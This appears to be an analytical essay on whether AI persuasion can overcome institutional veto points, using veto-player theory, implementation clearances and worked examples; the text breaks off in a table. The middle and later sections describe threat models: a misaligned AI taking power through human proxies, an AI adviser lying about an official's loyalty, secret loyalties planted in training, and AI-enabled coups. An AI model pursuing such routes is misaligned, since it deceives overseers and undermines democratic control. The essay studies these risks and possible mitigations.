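# Institutional veto points and the limits of AI persuasion

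## What it means to turn persuasion into outcomes

Conversational AI systems can change what people say they think. That does not mean they can also change what governments decide, what companies sign or what engineers build, because outcomes of that size usually need the agreement of many people and bodies, any of which can refuse.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a persuader. They compared the final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. By that measure, AI systems moved opinion further than expert humans did. The persuader's task was only to change the rating, so a chatbot that moved a participant from 40 to 55 had succeeded.

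Suppose a city has leaking pipes, and most of its residents have wanted a new water system for ten years. The council approved a plan, but the finance ministry refused the loan. When the ministry relented, a firm that had lost the bidding went to court, and a neighbouring town now objects to the site of the reservoir. (The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, uses a city's water supply to argue that intelligence is not what such places lack.) A chatbot that moved every resident another fifteen points in favour would not end the lawsuit or the neighbouring town's objection, at least at first.

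### The basic terms

Persuasion means changing what people believe, want or do through communication, whether by honest argument or by deception. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive language models, defines it about as broadly, as getting people to do, believe or say particular things. Many researchers prefer to separate manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness, from rational persuasion, which uses honest argument to lead people to beliefs they endorse as their own. They disagree about where to draw the line, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks. The difference may not affect outcomes until later. A council vote won with a lie counts the same on the day as one won with the truth, but opponents could discover the lie afterwards.

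Conversion is the step from changed minds to a concrete result, such as a law passed, a contract signed or a railway running. Tests of persuasive AI seldom measure this step. The risk analysis *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for instance, treats a significant shift in opinion as successful persuasion. That is a fair way to measure persuasion, but it doesn't show whether the shift led to a concrete result.

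The status quo is the policy or state of affairs that continues if nobody agrees on anything else. In the city, that means the leaking pipes. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The definition goes back to Tsebelis (1995), whose article *Decision Making in Political Systems* compares governments by their capacity to produce policy change. A veto player may be one person, such as a president, or a collective, such as a legislative chamber that agrees by majority vote. Some veto players get their veto from a constitution, while others gain it through politics. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* gives the example of a party that joins a governing coalition and so gains a say over any policy change.

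A veto point is a stage in a process where someone can stop a proposal. The council's vote on the water budget is a veto point, and the council majority is the veto player there. A court hearing on the contract is also a veto point, but many people may be able to force a hearing, including a losing bidder whose consent no law requires.

A clearance is one required agreement in the chain between a decision and its completion. The term is used in the study of what happens to government programmes after approval. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky popularised it with *Implementation* (1973), their book about a federal programme in Oakland, California. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, which describes the book, the people running such a programme needed approvals from a variety of participants and then had to maintain each agreement.

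A megaproject is a very large construction or engineering project, usually costing a billion dollars or more. High-speed railways and large dams are typical examples, and a big city's water system can also be one. Because these projects need money, land, permits and contractors over many years, people have many chances to say no.

### From message to outcome

Turning a message into a result in the world takes seven steps: reaching someone, holding their attention, changing a belief, changing an action, winning an official decision, surviving challenges to that decision, and carrying it out.

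To change an individual's actions, persuasive content has to reach them, keep them reading and change what they believe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. In an experiment, researchers take care of the first two steps by recruiting participants and opening the conversation for them. They then try to measure the change in belief by comparing ratings from before and after. Outside the laboratory, beliefs may be harder to change, because a mistaken belief can harm the person who holds it and because other people are arguing the opposite case.

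People may change their beliefs without changing what they do. An older essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, distinguishes beliefs that strongly influence people's actions from professed beliefs that mostly serve a social function, such as showing group membership. Professed beliefs are probably easier to change, but changing them has less effect. A resident can tell a chatbot that the water system is a good idea and still vote against the councillor who raises water bills to pay for it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured action in one of their experiments by counting donations of real money to a charity.

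From the official decision onward, the links concern institutions. Institutions act through people, but under rules about who may decide, on what grounds, by what date and subject to whose appeal. Even if most residents favour a water system, a majority of the council may not. If the council approves it, opponents can sue, a new council can reverse the vote, and the city still needs its loan, its permits, its contractor and access to the land. Each of these is a clearance, and some can lapse while the city waits for the others.

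Some persuaders can skip part of the chain. If a fraudster wants a pensioner's savings, the chain may end when the pensioner sends the money, so persuasion and conversion are nearly the same event. A lobbyist who wants a permit can skip the public and start with the official who issues it. But the lobbyist still has to reach, interest and convince that official as an individual, so the institutional links include the individual ones.

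The chance of an outcome equals the chance that a persuader moves enough of the public, multiplied by the chance that institutions deliver the outcome once the public has moved. Suppose, for illustration, that the first chance is 25 percent and the second is 10 percent. The outcome then has a 2.5 percent chance. A persuader who was certain to move the public would raise this to 10 percent, which is four times as high but still unlikely.

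But the calculation assumes the one in ten is fixed. If the same persuader can also win over the councillors, the ministry and the judge, the ceiling rises. Much of the dispute about AI persuasion is about how low the equivalent figure is for the outcomes people worry about, and whether persuasion can raise it.

### Why the later links matter for catastrophic risk

In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark concluded from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues that if AI can out-persuade people, those who control AI can change society. The experiments concern individuals, but the conclusion also depends on the institutional links between persuasion and outcomes, and a survey rating cannot establish that those links hold.

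The same gap appears in some accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a route in which an AI combines communication, long-range planning and social engineering (deceiving people into granting access or giving up information). How dangerous this route is depends on what the AI has to obtain and who can refuse it. An AI may need only one technician and one signature to get a safety check skipped, but to get a country to give up control of its army, it would need the cooperation of ministers, generals, probably a legislature, and a great many soldiers. Strong persuasion could therefore be very dangerous in a laboratory with weak internal checks but achieve much less in a national government. The reverse could be true if the government has come to rely on an AI adviser and the laboratory has not.

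It also depends on who is doing the persuading.

A campaign or a company usually wants a result that will survive a challenge. A party wants votes that count, and a builder wants a permit that a court will not annul, so both have reason to go through the veto points rather than around them. Their rivals may be able to buy the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues say that users such as political campaigns, lobbying firms and fundraising drives could beat opponents who have stronger cases or more talented human advocates. They think persuasive AI could concentrate influence among the already powerful or, if it became cheap and widely available, help small charities and people who represent themselves in court.

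A small group seeking power may care little whether any particular proposal passes. It may instead want to control the offices that hold vetoes, or to remove the vetoes. If the group keeps its supporters, delay hurts it less than it hurts a builder making loan payments. Exclusive access to the best AI systems would help the group a good deal, because its rivals could not respond with equally good ones.

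A misaligned AI is a system that pursues objectives its developers did not intend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out the core worry that an agent much more intelligent than people, with problematic objectives, would plausibly have reason to seek power over them as a means to its other ends. Such an AI has no vote or office, so it has to work through people until it controls machinery of its own. At the start, the staff who audit it may matter more to it than politicians or anyone else.

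AI persuasion can also look like ordinary advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI in government, imagines a busy politician whose AI adviser has been right many times, sometimes when the politician was wrong. One day the AI falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. The politician has no reason to doubt this claim more than the others, and memos and constituents' emails, some of which the same AI helped shape, seem to confirm it. The essay also considers models in which a hostile actor has planted secret loyalties by tampering with their training. A small group and an AI persuader then work together, and the official taking the advice may not notice either.

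For an AI that can plan better than any human, though, persuasion would be only one way to gain power. *Risks from AI persuasion* makes this point about manipulation generally. Such a system might also break into computers or speed up research into technologies that reduce its need for human help. A veto point that stops an argument does not necessarily stop an intrusion, so a finding that institutions resist persuasion would show a limit on only one route to power, and the others would need to be assessed separately.

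### Three views and where they part

One view is that institutions limit what persuasion can achieve, because better arguments leave unchanged many of the interests that lead veto players to refuse. This view also draws on Tsebelis's book *Veto Players*, which argues that policy becomes harder to change as veto players increase in number or grow further apart in ideology.

Others, however, argue that a capable persuader can get past vetoes by winning over or bribing the people who hold them. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that it can also do so by helping human proxies take power themselves.

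Another view is that veto points let persuaders block change, because someone who prefers the status quo has to win over only one of those who must agree.

These positions overlap more than their holders may suppose. A city can be a hard place to build in and an easy place to obstruct for the same reason, and a persuader may fail to move a legislature yet succeed with the one official who can hold up its decision. They part on several points of fact:

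- whether persuasion that works on recruited, attentive participants still works on people who can ignore the message and who hear the other side;
- whether policy follows when public opinion does shift;
- whether judges, permit officers and procurement staff, who decide under rules and often on a written record, are as movable as survey participants;
- whether large projects fail because somebody vetoed them, or because of bad forecasts, poor management and other causes that would sink them even if everyone agreed;
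- whether veto points hold when a leader with enough support wants them gone.

The dispute over large projects affects how much we can conclude from the city's missing water system. If most such failures come from bad cost estimates, even a long list of them is weak evidence that refusals limit persuaders. The dispute over leaders matters most for the small group and the misaligned AI, because a group that wants control of the state may be content to see the permit office closed, whereas a campaign that wants a lawful permit needs the office.

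## The case that institutions cap what persuasion can achieve

People who think institutions cap persuasion usually start by arguing that ignorance isn't the obstacle. In his October 2025 column *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama recalls hearing an engineer from a leading AI company tell an audience that artificial general intelligence (AI with the cognitive abilities of a human being) would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama thought the engineer had misidentified the problem, since people already know what a good municipal water system looks like.

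According to Fukuyama, such a city lacks agreement. Residents don't want to pay more for water. Unionised workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want crews digging up the streets. The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. Many poor countries also have water mafias, which buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and will use violence against anyone who gets in the way. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligent machine might understand all of this but would have "no way of overcoming" it.

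The column is mainly about economic growth, and Fukuyama's central claim is that intelligence is not the binding constraint on it. A binding constraint is the one shortage that limits the result, so adding more of any other ingredient achieves nothing. If consent is the binding constraint on a water system, a better argument for the system won't help, because the city isn't short of arguments.

But these people refuse for different reasons. The water mafia knows what a public system would do to its business, and the workers would lose their jobs whatever anyone told them about public health. The finance minister's refusal, though, is partly based on a belief about priorities that could be wrong. A good analyst might show that the leaks cost the treasury more each year than a loan would. Some residents may also be mistaken, if they pay a mafia more for water than they would pay the new utility.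 A persuader might win over the minister and these residents. Fukuyama also doesn't show which of these people could stop the project. The finance minister probably holds a formal veto, while the others would have to strike, lobby or threaten somebody who has one.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think debates about superintelligence confuse capability with power. Capability is roughly what a system can do when someone sets it a task. Power, in their definition, is the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. An AI that can draft a perfect payment order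 has a capability, but this gives it no power over the money if the bank won't act on the order without two human signatures.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can escape human control only if its growing capability first gives it power. They want to prevent that step, whereas people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power somehow, and so concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would use audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and permissions limited to what a system's job requires. They also count on the financial controls and safety regulations that already surround important decisions, and they expect organisations to make an AI prove itself on minor work before trusting it with anything consequential. Many of these controls are veto points or could easily become them.

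In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power are external to AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They give the example of air traffic control, where institutional inertia has kept mid-twentieth-century technology in use even though the enormous cost of failing to modernise has become apparent. Even an excellent argument for new equipment would probably add little.

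They say these limits are external and should be, so their thesis is partly a recommendation that people keep the limits in place. In *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, Fukuyama doubts that people will, and warns that they will delegate too much authority to machines. An agency that lets an AI approve permits, for example, has given up its veto without anyone having to persuade it to.

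The distinction between capability and power is also hard to apply to persuasion, because a persuader acts through other people's power. An AI without a bank account, for example, can ask someone who has one to make a payment. The gap between its capability and its power therefore depends on how many people with signing authority, keys or votes will do what it suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, the gap would stay wide. But their analysis leaves out military AI, so it offers little reassurance about a group that wants to take over a state.

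### Three veto players and a water bill

Tsebelis's theory can be used to calculate when a veto stops change. Each veto player has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. The winset is the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo, and if it is empty, policy does not change. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) uses the size of the winset as a rough measure of how easily a political system can change its policies.

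Suppose a city charges 6 dollars for a given quantity of water, and three veto players must agree to any new price. Their ideal prices are 2, 5 and 9 dollars. Each accepts a new price only if it is closer to their ideal than 6 dollars is.

| Ideal price | Distance from 6 | Prices the player accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | between −2 (a subsidy) and 6 |
| 5 | 1 | between 4 and 6 |
| 9 | 3 | between 6 and 12 |

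Two players want a price below 6 and one wants a price above it, so no change is acceptable to all three. The winset is empty, and the price stays at 6.

Suppose a campaign for cheaper water finds an excellent persuader, who moves the player at 9 down to 7, two-thirds of the way to the current price of 6. That player now accepts only prices between 6 and 8, while the other two still insist on a price below 6, so the price does not change. If the persuader moves the same player down to 5.5, all three players will accept any price between 5 and 6, and that range becomes the winset.

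Persuasion therefore achieves nothing until the player being persuaded moves below 6, and very little just after that. When that player is at 5.9, the winset runs only from 5.8 to 6. It grows until the player reaches 5, then stops, because the player who wanted 5 from the start rejects anything below 4.

The persuader could also have picked the wrong person. Moving the player at 5 to 3 or 8 would have changed nothing, because the players at 2 and 9 together already rule out every alternative. Tsebelis calls the middle player "absorbed", because even abolishing that player's veto would have made no difference. The calculation doesn't include residents, so winning them over leaves the winset empty unless a veto player moves in response.

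Average changes in opinion can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose the player at 9 is a council of five that decides by majority, with members at 4, 7, 9, 10 and 12. On a single scale like this one, the middle member's preference wins a majority vote, so the council behaves like one player at 9. If one persuader lowers every member's position by 2 dollars, the middle member is at 7 and there is no price cut. If another persuader moves only two members, from 7 to 5 and from 9 to 5.5, a majority supports a cut. A study of average opinion change would still rank the first persuader higher, with an average shift of 2 dollars compared with 1.10 for the second.

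The best argument for a cap holds even if AI systems move opinion further than expert humans do. One can still expect most of that movement to be too small to change policy, or to happen in people who have no veto.

In this simplified example, the veto players can't trade concessions on water for concessions on other issues, as real politicians do. Tsebelis allows for several issues at once and for the many different majorities that can form in a large legislature. Those shifting majorities let small changes through even when three individuals in the same positions would be deadlocked. Tsebelis uses this to explain why the Clinton administration's ambitious health plan failed while smaller health reforms were later possible.

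The players also know exactly where the status quo is, which real officials may not. If an audit showed that hidden fees had pushed the true price of water to 10 dollars, all three players would want it lower, and any price between 8 and 10 would satisfy them. A persuader with good evidence would have broken the deadlock by correcting a factual mistake, without changing anyone's ideal price.

Tsebelis argues that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when they are further apart, and when each is more internally united. Later work on labour law in Europe found that governments with more veto players passed fewer significant laws. But the political scientist David Mayhew counted important US federal laws and found no significant difference between years when one party controlled the presidency and Congress and years when control was split. Tsebelis replies that major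 bills needed votes from both parties anyway, because ending a Senate filibuster takes three-fifths of the chamber. That is plausible, but he offered this explanation after the result was known.

The European Union is a clearer example. Before 1987, its national governments normally had to agree unanimously in the Council of Ministers, so each had a veto. The Single European Act let a qualified majority (more than half of the votes, but fewer than all) decide many questions. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and Tsebelis says the EU completed its single market within five years. Changing the voting rule achieved what years of argument under unanimity had not. However, every government had to agree to the Act itself, and so to losing some of its vetoes.

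### The same doctors in three countries

The political scientist Ellen Immergut came to a similar idea by studying interest groups. In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990), she asked why doctors had blocked national health insurance in some European countries but failed to in others. Doctors in Sweden, France and Switzerland all had a legal monopoly on medical practice, and leading private practitioners in all three countries objected to the reforms, yet the results were very different. The usual explanation, that doctors are a powerful profession, could not alone account for the difference.

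Swedish doctors fared worse than their French and Swiss colleagues, even though well over 90 percent of them belonged to a single medical association. They were also scarcer, which ought to have strengthened their bargaining position. By 1970 Sweden had introduced national health insurance, controlled doctors' fees and put all hospital doctors on salary. French doctors were divided among competing organisations, yet they won concessions from parliament during the Fourth Republic (1946–1958). France introduced insurance and fee controls but not a salaried hospital service. Swiss politicians tried many times to enact national health insurance but had still not succeeded by 1970.

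Immergut explains the pattern by where decisions could be blocked in each country. Sweden's government had a reliable majority in parliament, so once ministers had decided, the doctors had no one left to lobby who could change the outcome. French governments lacked stable majorities, and members of parliament could overturn what ministers had agreed. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had passed. Immergut concludes that veto points are features of political systems, not of groups in society. Three countries are a small sample, and they differ in other ways, but the comparison supports the lesson of the water bill that a persuader's results depend on whether the people who will listen have the power to decide.

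Any cap that institutions place on persuasion varies from country to country. In a system like Sweden's, someone who could win over a few ministers would have faced few further obstacles.

The United States is closer to the other extreme. In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), an essay for The American Interest, Fukuyama calls it a "vetocracy", a system whose checks and balances have come to let too many people block policy changes, often through lawsuits. Congress widened the right to sue, and private suits to enforce federal law rose from fewer than 100 a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. A side that loses in the legislature can continue the fight in court. Tsebelis deliberately excludes courts, influential ministers and army officers from his count of veto players, so his count can understate how many people can block a change.

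### Seventy clearances in Oakland

A project can also fail without serious opponents. In the late 1960s, the US government's Economic Development Administration (EDA) set out to reduce unemployment among minorities in Oakland, California. Under the plan described in *The EDA in Oakland*, public money would pay for a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. The government had set aside the money, local people seemed to be in favour, and there was little visible conflict. Yet several years later, almost none of the plan had been carried out.

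The subtitle of Pressman and Wildavsky's book on the programme includes the words "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All". They counted about 70 clearances that the programme needed and pointed out that, if each is independent, the chance that everyone agrees is the chance of one agreement raised to the 70th power.

| Chance of agreement at each clearance | Chance that all 70 agree | Roughly |
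|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.00000016 | 1 in 6 million |
| 90% | 0.0006 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 95% | 0.03 | 1 in 36 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 1 in 2 |

The programme almost always fails even when each participant is 95 percent likely to agree. This can happen without deep disagreement or anyone setting out to block it. That looks discouraging for a persuader, because raising the chance of agreement at every clearance from 80 to 90 percent makes success nearly 4,000 times as likely but still very unlikely.

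The same arithmetic is much less reassuring about an extremely good persuader. Someone who could raise the chance of each clearance from 95 to 99 percent would raise the programme's chance of success from 3 percent to about 50 percent. At 99.9 percent per clearance, it would be 93 percent. If the model were right, a long chain of approvals would stop a moderately better persuader but not an extremely good one.

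There are good reasons to doubt the model, however. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that the model's "proof" depends on its assumptions, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out. The model also seems too pessimistic. If a programme needed 70 approvals and each had a 90 percent chance, it would almost never succeed, yet governments do build airports and pay pensions.

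### What happens after the first no

The best-known revision is associated with Elinor Bowen, who in 1982 relaxed the assumption that the outcome of each clearance is independent of the others. In practice, people who want a project can ask again after a refusal, combine several clearances into one negotiation, or use early approvals to encourage later ones.

Asking again has a large effect. Suppose each clearance has an 80 percent chance on any one attempt, and the applicant gets three independent attempts. All three fail 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the applicant has a 99.2 percent chance of getting each clearance. The chance of getting all 70 rises from 1 in 6 million with one attempt at each to about 57 percent with three. With two attempts it would be about 6 percent, and with four about 89 percent.

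If the applicant could keep asking indefinitely, success would be certain and would take about 88 attempts on average instead of 70. On these assumptions, a programme that looked impossible needs only about a quarter more attempts than one that runs perfectly smoothly.

Bundling helps by reducing the number of separate approvals needed. If the 70 clearances became ten packages, each with an 80 percent chance of acceptance, the overall chance would be about 11 percent with one attempt at each and 92 percent with three. Correlation between decisions can help even more. If all 70 officials simply followed the mayor, and the mayor had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the programme would also have an 80 percent chance. Both applicants and opponents in that city should spend most of their time on the mayor, because the officials would follow a refusal too.

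These calculations make refusals look temporary, and some are. France's left-wing president, François Mitterrand, refused to sign measures that the right-wing parliamentary majority tried to enact as government ordinances. According to Tsebelis, the majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which the president could not veto.

Other vetoes are temporary but expensive. In the 1970s, the Port of Oakland planned to dredge its harbour for a new class of larger container ships. It needed approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency and several other federal and state bodies, and opponents sued over one plan after another for disposing of the toxic mud. Fukuyama reports that the final plan was not ready until 1994, at many times the original cost estimate. The port got its approval, but a company with loans to repay might have gone bankrupt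 waiting for it.

Some people will never agree. Repeated requests are independent trials only if the answer depends on something that varies, such as the official's workload or the quality of the application. A water mafia will give the same answer each time. If every holder of a clearance has a 1 percent chance of being immovable, and all the rest agree eventually, a programme with unlimited retries gets every clearance 49 percent of the time. If the chance of being immovable is 5 percent, that falls to 3 percent. These results match the 99 and 95 percent rows of the table because the multiplication is the same. Retries remove the accidental refusals but not the firm ones, and a fairly small share of firm ones is enough to bring back most of the original pessimism.

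How firm a refusal is often depends on the reason for it. An official who thinks a cost forecast is wrong may agree once somebody produces a better one, and a patient, well-informed AI could probably overcome many refusals of that kind. But if automation really will eliminate the jobs of the workers at the water authority, accurate information only confirms that they are right to object, and a guarantee of work would do more to change their minds than another argument. An AI might still deceive them, at least until the layoffs began.

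The number of vetoes alone therefore doesn't cap what persuasion can achieve. It is easier to build in a city where a project needs 70 approvals from officials who will each agree by the third request than in a city where it needs one approval from someone who would lose their livelihood by giving it.

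## The case that a capable persuader can get past veto holders

The calculations so far assume that the number of veto players is fixed and that a persuader can only argue with them. Some writers reject the first assumption because someone who wants power rather than a new law may need very few people. Others reject the second because a persuader can also offer veto players something in return for their agreement.

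### Proxies, patience and many bets

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that Lenin and Napoleon Bonaparte took control of large states with human abilities. It argues that an AI slightly more persuasive than such people could presumably help someone else do the same. The AI would need an ambitious person to act as its proxy, but it would not need to hold office itself. The essay presents this route as a lower bound and predicts that a superintelligent AI would find quicker ones.

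A friend of the author objected that power is mostly an efficient market, where so many people look for easy profits that few remain. Ambitious people have likewise already tried the easy ways to gain power, and their rivals have learned to block them. The friend added that people, unlike software, notice an unfamiliar trick and push back. On this view, an AI's proxy would face many opponents who are not veto players under any constitution.

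The essay's first answer is that an AI could be patient. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for a crisis. It might not have to wait long, since AI could itself cause mass unemployment. The second answer is that an AI could support a range of proxies and put more effort into those who make progress.

If each of a hundred independent proxies has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. But the proxies would not be independent, because they would compete for the same offices, and investigators who caught one would look for others. If each has a 5 percent chance of exposure, and one exposure ends the scheme, the chance that all hundred stay hidden is 0.6 percent. Adding proxies therefore raises both the chance that one succeeds and the chance that the scheme is exposed. The friend's claim that societies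 react implies that the second calculation is closer to the truth.

The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks. The essay concedes that most people who set out to take over a state fail, and the famous exceptions mostly rose once, in one country, so it is hard to separate their talent from their timing. Even dictators had to work within limits set by other people. The essay replies that twentieth-century dictators could still order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, which would be enough for an AI that wanted machinery of its own. That seems right about what dictators can do, but it doesn't show that any human or AI can reliably become a dictator.

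The essay is more convincing when it names the leaders of AI companies as a persuader's first and most obvious targets, because their models already reach so many people and organisations. A persuader who won over one such leader would not have to move public opinion, and might need few approvals inside the company.

### An adviser with a good record

That leader would probably not experience the persuasion as a sales pitch. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting a very capable AI will usually be in a person's interest, so the main question is whether they notice the one time it misleads them. The politician in its story learned to listen to the AI after dismissing its concerns about an infrastructure bill and then seeing the state spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The paper claims only that such an AI could persuade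 most people of something slightly outlandish, such as the disloyalty of an old colleague, but perhaps not that 1 + 1 = 3.

One objection is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to happen. The essay answers that in January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the AI model Grok would join Google's on the Pentagon's network. Another objection is that people resist claims they have reason to disbelieve. The essay answers that most of their incentives will favour belief, since a politician who double-checks everything will work more slowly than rivals who don't.

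The essay also doubts that the truth will come out, because people often keep false beliefs even when others try to correct them. Its example is the tobacco executives who said for years that smoking was safe. But they were paid to say so, and some may never have believed it, so the example is weak evidence about honest people with a bad adviser. The essay's better reason for doubt is that an AI that chooses and summarises what a politician reads can leave out the correction or present it badly.

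A good record also justifies less trust than it seems to. If an adviser has made 200 surprising claims and all were right, the chance that the next one is wrong is about 0.5 percent (1 in 202) by a standard rule of thumb, Laplace's rule of succession. The rule applies only if the next claim is like the others, and an AI that lied only when a lie mattered most would have the same record as an honest one until its first lie. However good the record, a careful official would therefore check the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, using sources that the AI had not supplied.

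A commenter on the essay replied that human technical advisers already hold this position. They often exaggerate threats in their own field or lean towards one party, and politicians trust them too much or too little. They have influence but don't rule, and democracies have survived them. The author answered that human advisers cannot reach many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still do most of the thinking about whom to believe. An AI could be both adviser and executive assistant, and much of what the politician knew would come through it.

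The two disagreed less by the end. The commenter accepted that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to somewhat more capable AIs on every question of strategy, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this. Under the broad definition used here, the word fits whenever the advice changes what an official believes or does. But the commenter was right that the danger depends more on how much officials defer than on how eloquent the AI is. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used fourteen-minute conversations with an unfamiliar AI, so they cannot measure the effect of trust earned over a year.

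A shared adviser also makes long approval chains easier to get through. If all 70 officials follow the same AI, they behave like the officials who followed the mayor, and the AI has to settle on only one answer. For a related reason, *Powerful misaligned AIs* recommends that governments avoid giving copies of one AI a large shared memory, because it would help the copies coordinate.

It also recommends setting AIs with conflicting goals to catch one another's lies. This could work, but only if exposing the first AI served the second AI's goals and the second was able to do it. The politician would then have to decide which AI to believe. Some politicians would recognise the lie, while others would trust their favourite AI even more, lose faith in both, or assume the disagreement came from an ordinary error.

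### Replacing the people who could refuse

Even a ruler with no legal opponents needs other people's support. *Who Gets What and Why* (2026) summarises Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith's selectorate theory, which holds that leaders stay in power by giving benefits to a winning coalition, the people whose support they require. In an autocracy, these might be the top generals, a security service and a few oligarchs. In a public company, they might be the board, the big shareholders and some indispensable executives. Each group could refuse to cooperate, and so could the people who carry out its orders. Soldiers, for example, have no formal veto, but a coup stops if enough of them stay in barracks.

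*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove the informal veto held by the people a leader relies on. Officials have refused instructions they thought unethical, whistleblowers have exposed companies, and soldiers have often declined to join coups. If AI systems and robots did those jobs and obeyed one person, that person would not need to persuade anyone. The machines would not have to replace a whole army, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

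Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly obtain an AI workforce loyal to them alone. Someone inside an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty that testers miss, and those systems could pass it on when they help design their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its advice against everyone else. Each makes the others easier. For example, a leader whose AI staff are openly loyal can have them insert the secret loyalties.

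Davidson and colleagues mainly claim that people who used to need persuading would no longer matter. They mention a route in which somebody uses extremely strong persuasion to be granted control of a government, but they leave it out of their analysis. Persuasion would still matter earlier on, because somebody has to approve deploying the AI. In one of their scenarios, a popular president deploys loyal AI across the executive branch despite media outcry and resignations, and judges under pressure allow it. Courts and legislatures could refuse at that stage, while they still had human staff to support them.

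The argument also assumes a great deal of technical progress. It requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed for seizing power, and the fully automated military version also requires robots that can replace soldiers. Until a government has deployed such systems, a would-be ruler still needs people's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues accept this and argue for setting limits in advance. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

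Others have reached similar conclusions about how many people are needed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their systems internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers do what once took many conspirators. A 2026 forum post, *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model already makes some coups more plausible by shrinking the coalition needed for targeted disruption. But disrupting a state takes fewer people than governing one, so a smaller coalition for disruption is only weak evidence that governing would also need fewer people.

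The informal veto could also disappear without anyone planning it or persuading the people who hold it to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes the cheaper or better option, competition pushes decision-makers to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose out to those who don't. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens' work, so a general strike would threaten it less.

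### Buying agreement

Most veto players will keep their jobs for now, and many of them refuse for reasons that no argument will change. A persuader can instead try to change what they lose by refusing. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to get somebody to do something is to make it truly in their interest and then show them the evidence. Binder thinks most persuasion already works this way, without manipulation.

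Two people can usually find only a limited number of deals that benefit both. A persuader who knows what many people want can find far more by arranging trades among them, and can take a share. Binder compares this with a market maker in finance, who buys shares from people who want to sell now, sells them later to people who want to buy, and keeps the difference in price. A persuader who has nothing that a veto player wants may still be able to arrange a trade with somebody who does.

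Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson in the US Senate of the 1950s, as described in Robert Caro's biography *Master of the Senate*. The Democratic leader had almost no formal authority, and the previous two had lost their Senate seats. Seniority largely determined committee assignments, so many senators sat on committees that suited them badly. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. By persuading senators to exchange seats, he could give several of them something they valued more, which left them grateful to him and wary of displeasing him.

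Johnson traded many other things too. He learned who needed campaign money, who needed a bill to pass, and who only needed to be seen voting a certain way, and he exchanged support on one bill for support on another. Binder stresses that many senators disliked and distrusted him. His power came from persistence and knowing what people wanted.

Johnson had much the same formal powers as the two previous leaders, which suggests that political skill can make a large difference even when the rules stay fixed, though three leaders are a tiny sample. An AI could keep track of many more people than Johnson could, search more combinations of trades, and solve some people's problems directly. Binder expects this would make it superhumanly persuasive without having to deceive anyone.

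### How a payment opens an empty winset

In the water price example, the three veto players' ideal prices were 2, 5 and 9 dollars, the current price was 6, and no new price suited all three. Suppose the three are public bodies, and each loses 1 million dollars a year for every dollar between the actual price and its ideal. Someone proposes a price of 5, with the first two bodies each paying 0.75 million dollars a year into the third body's budget.

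| Ideal price | Change in distance from ideal | Gain before payments (millions) | Payment (millions) | Gain after payments (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
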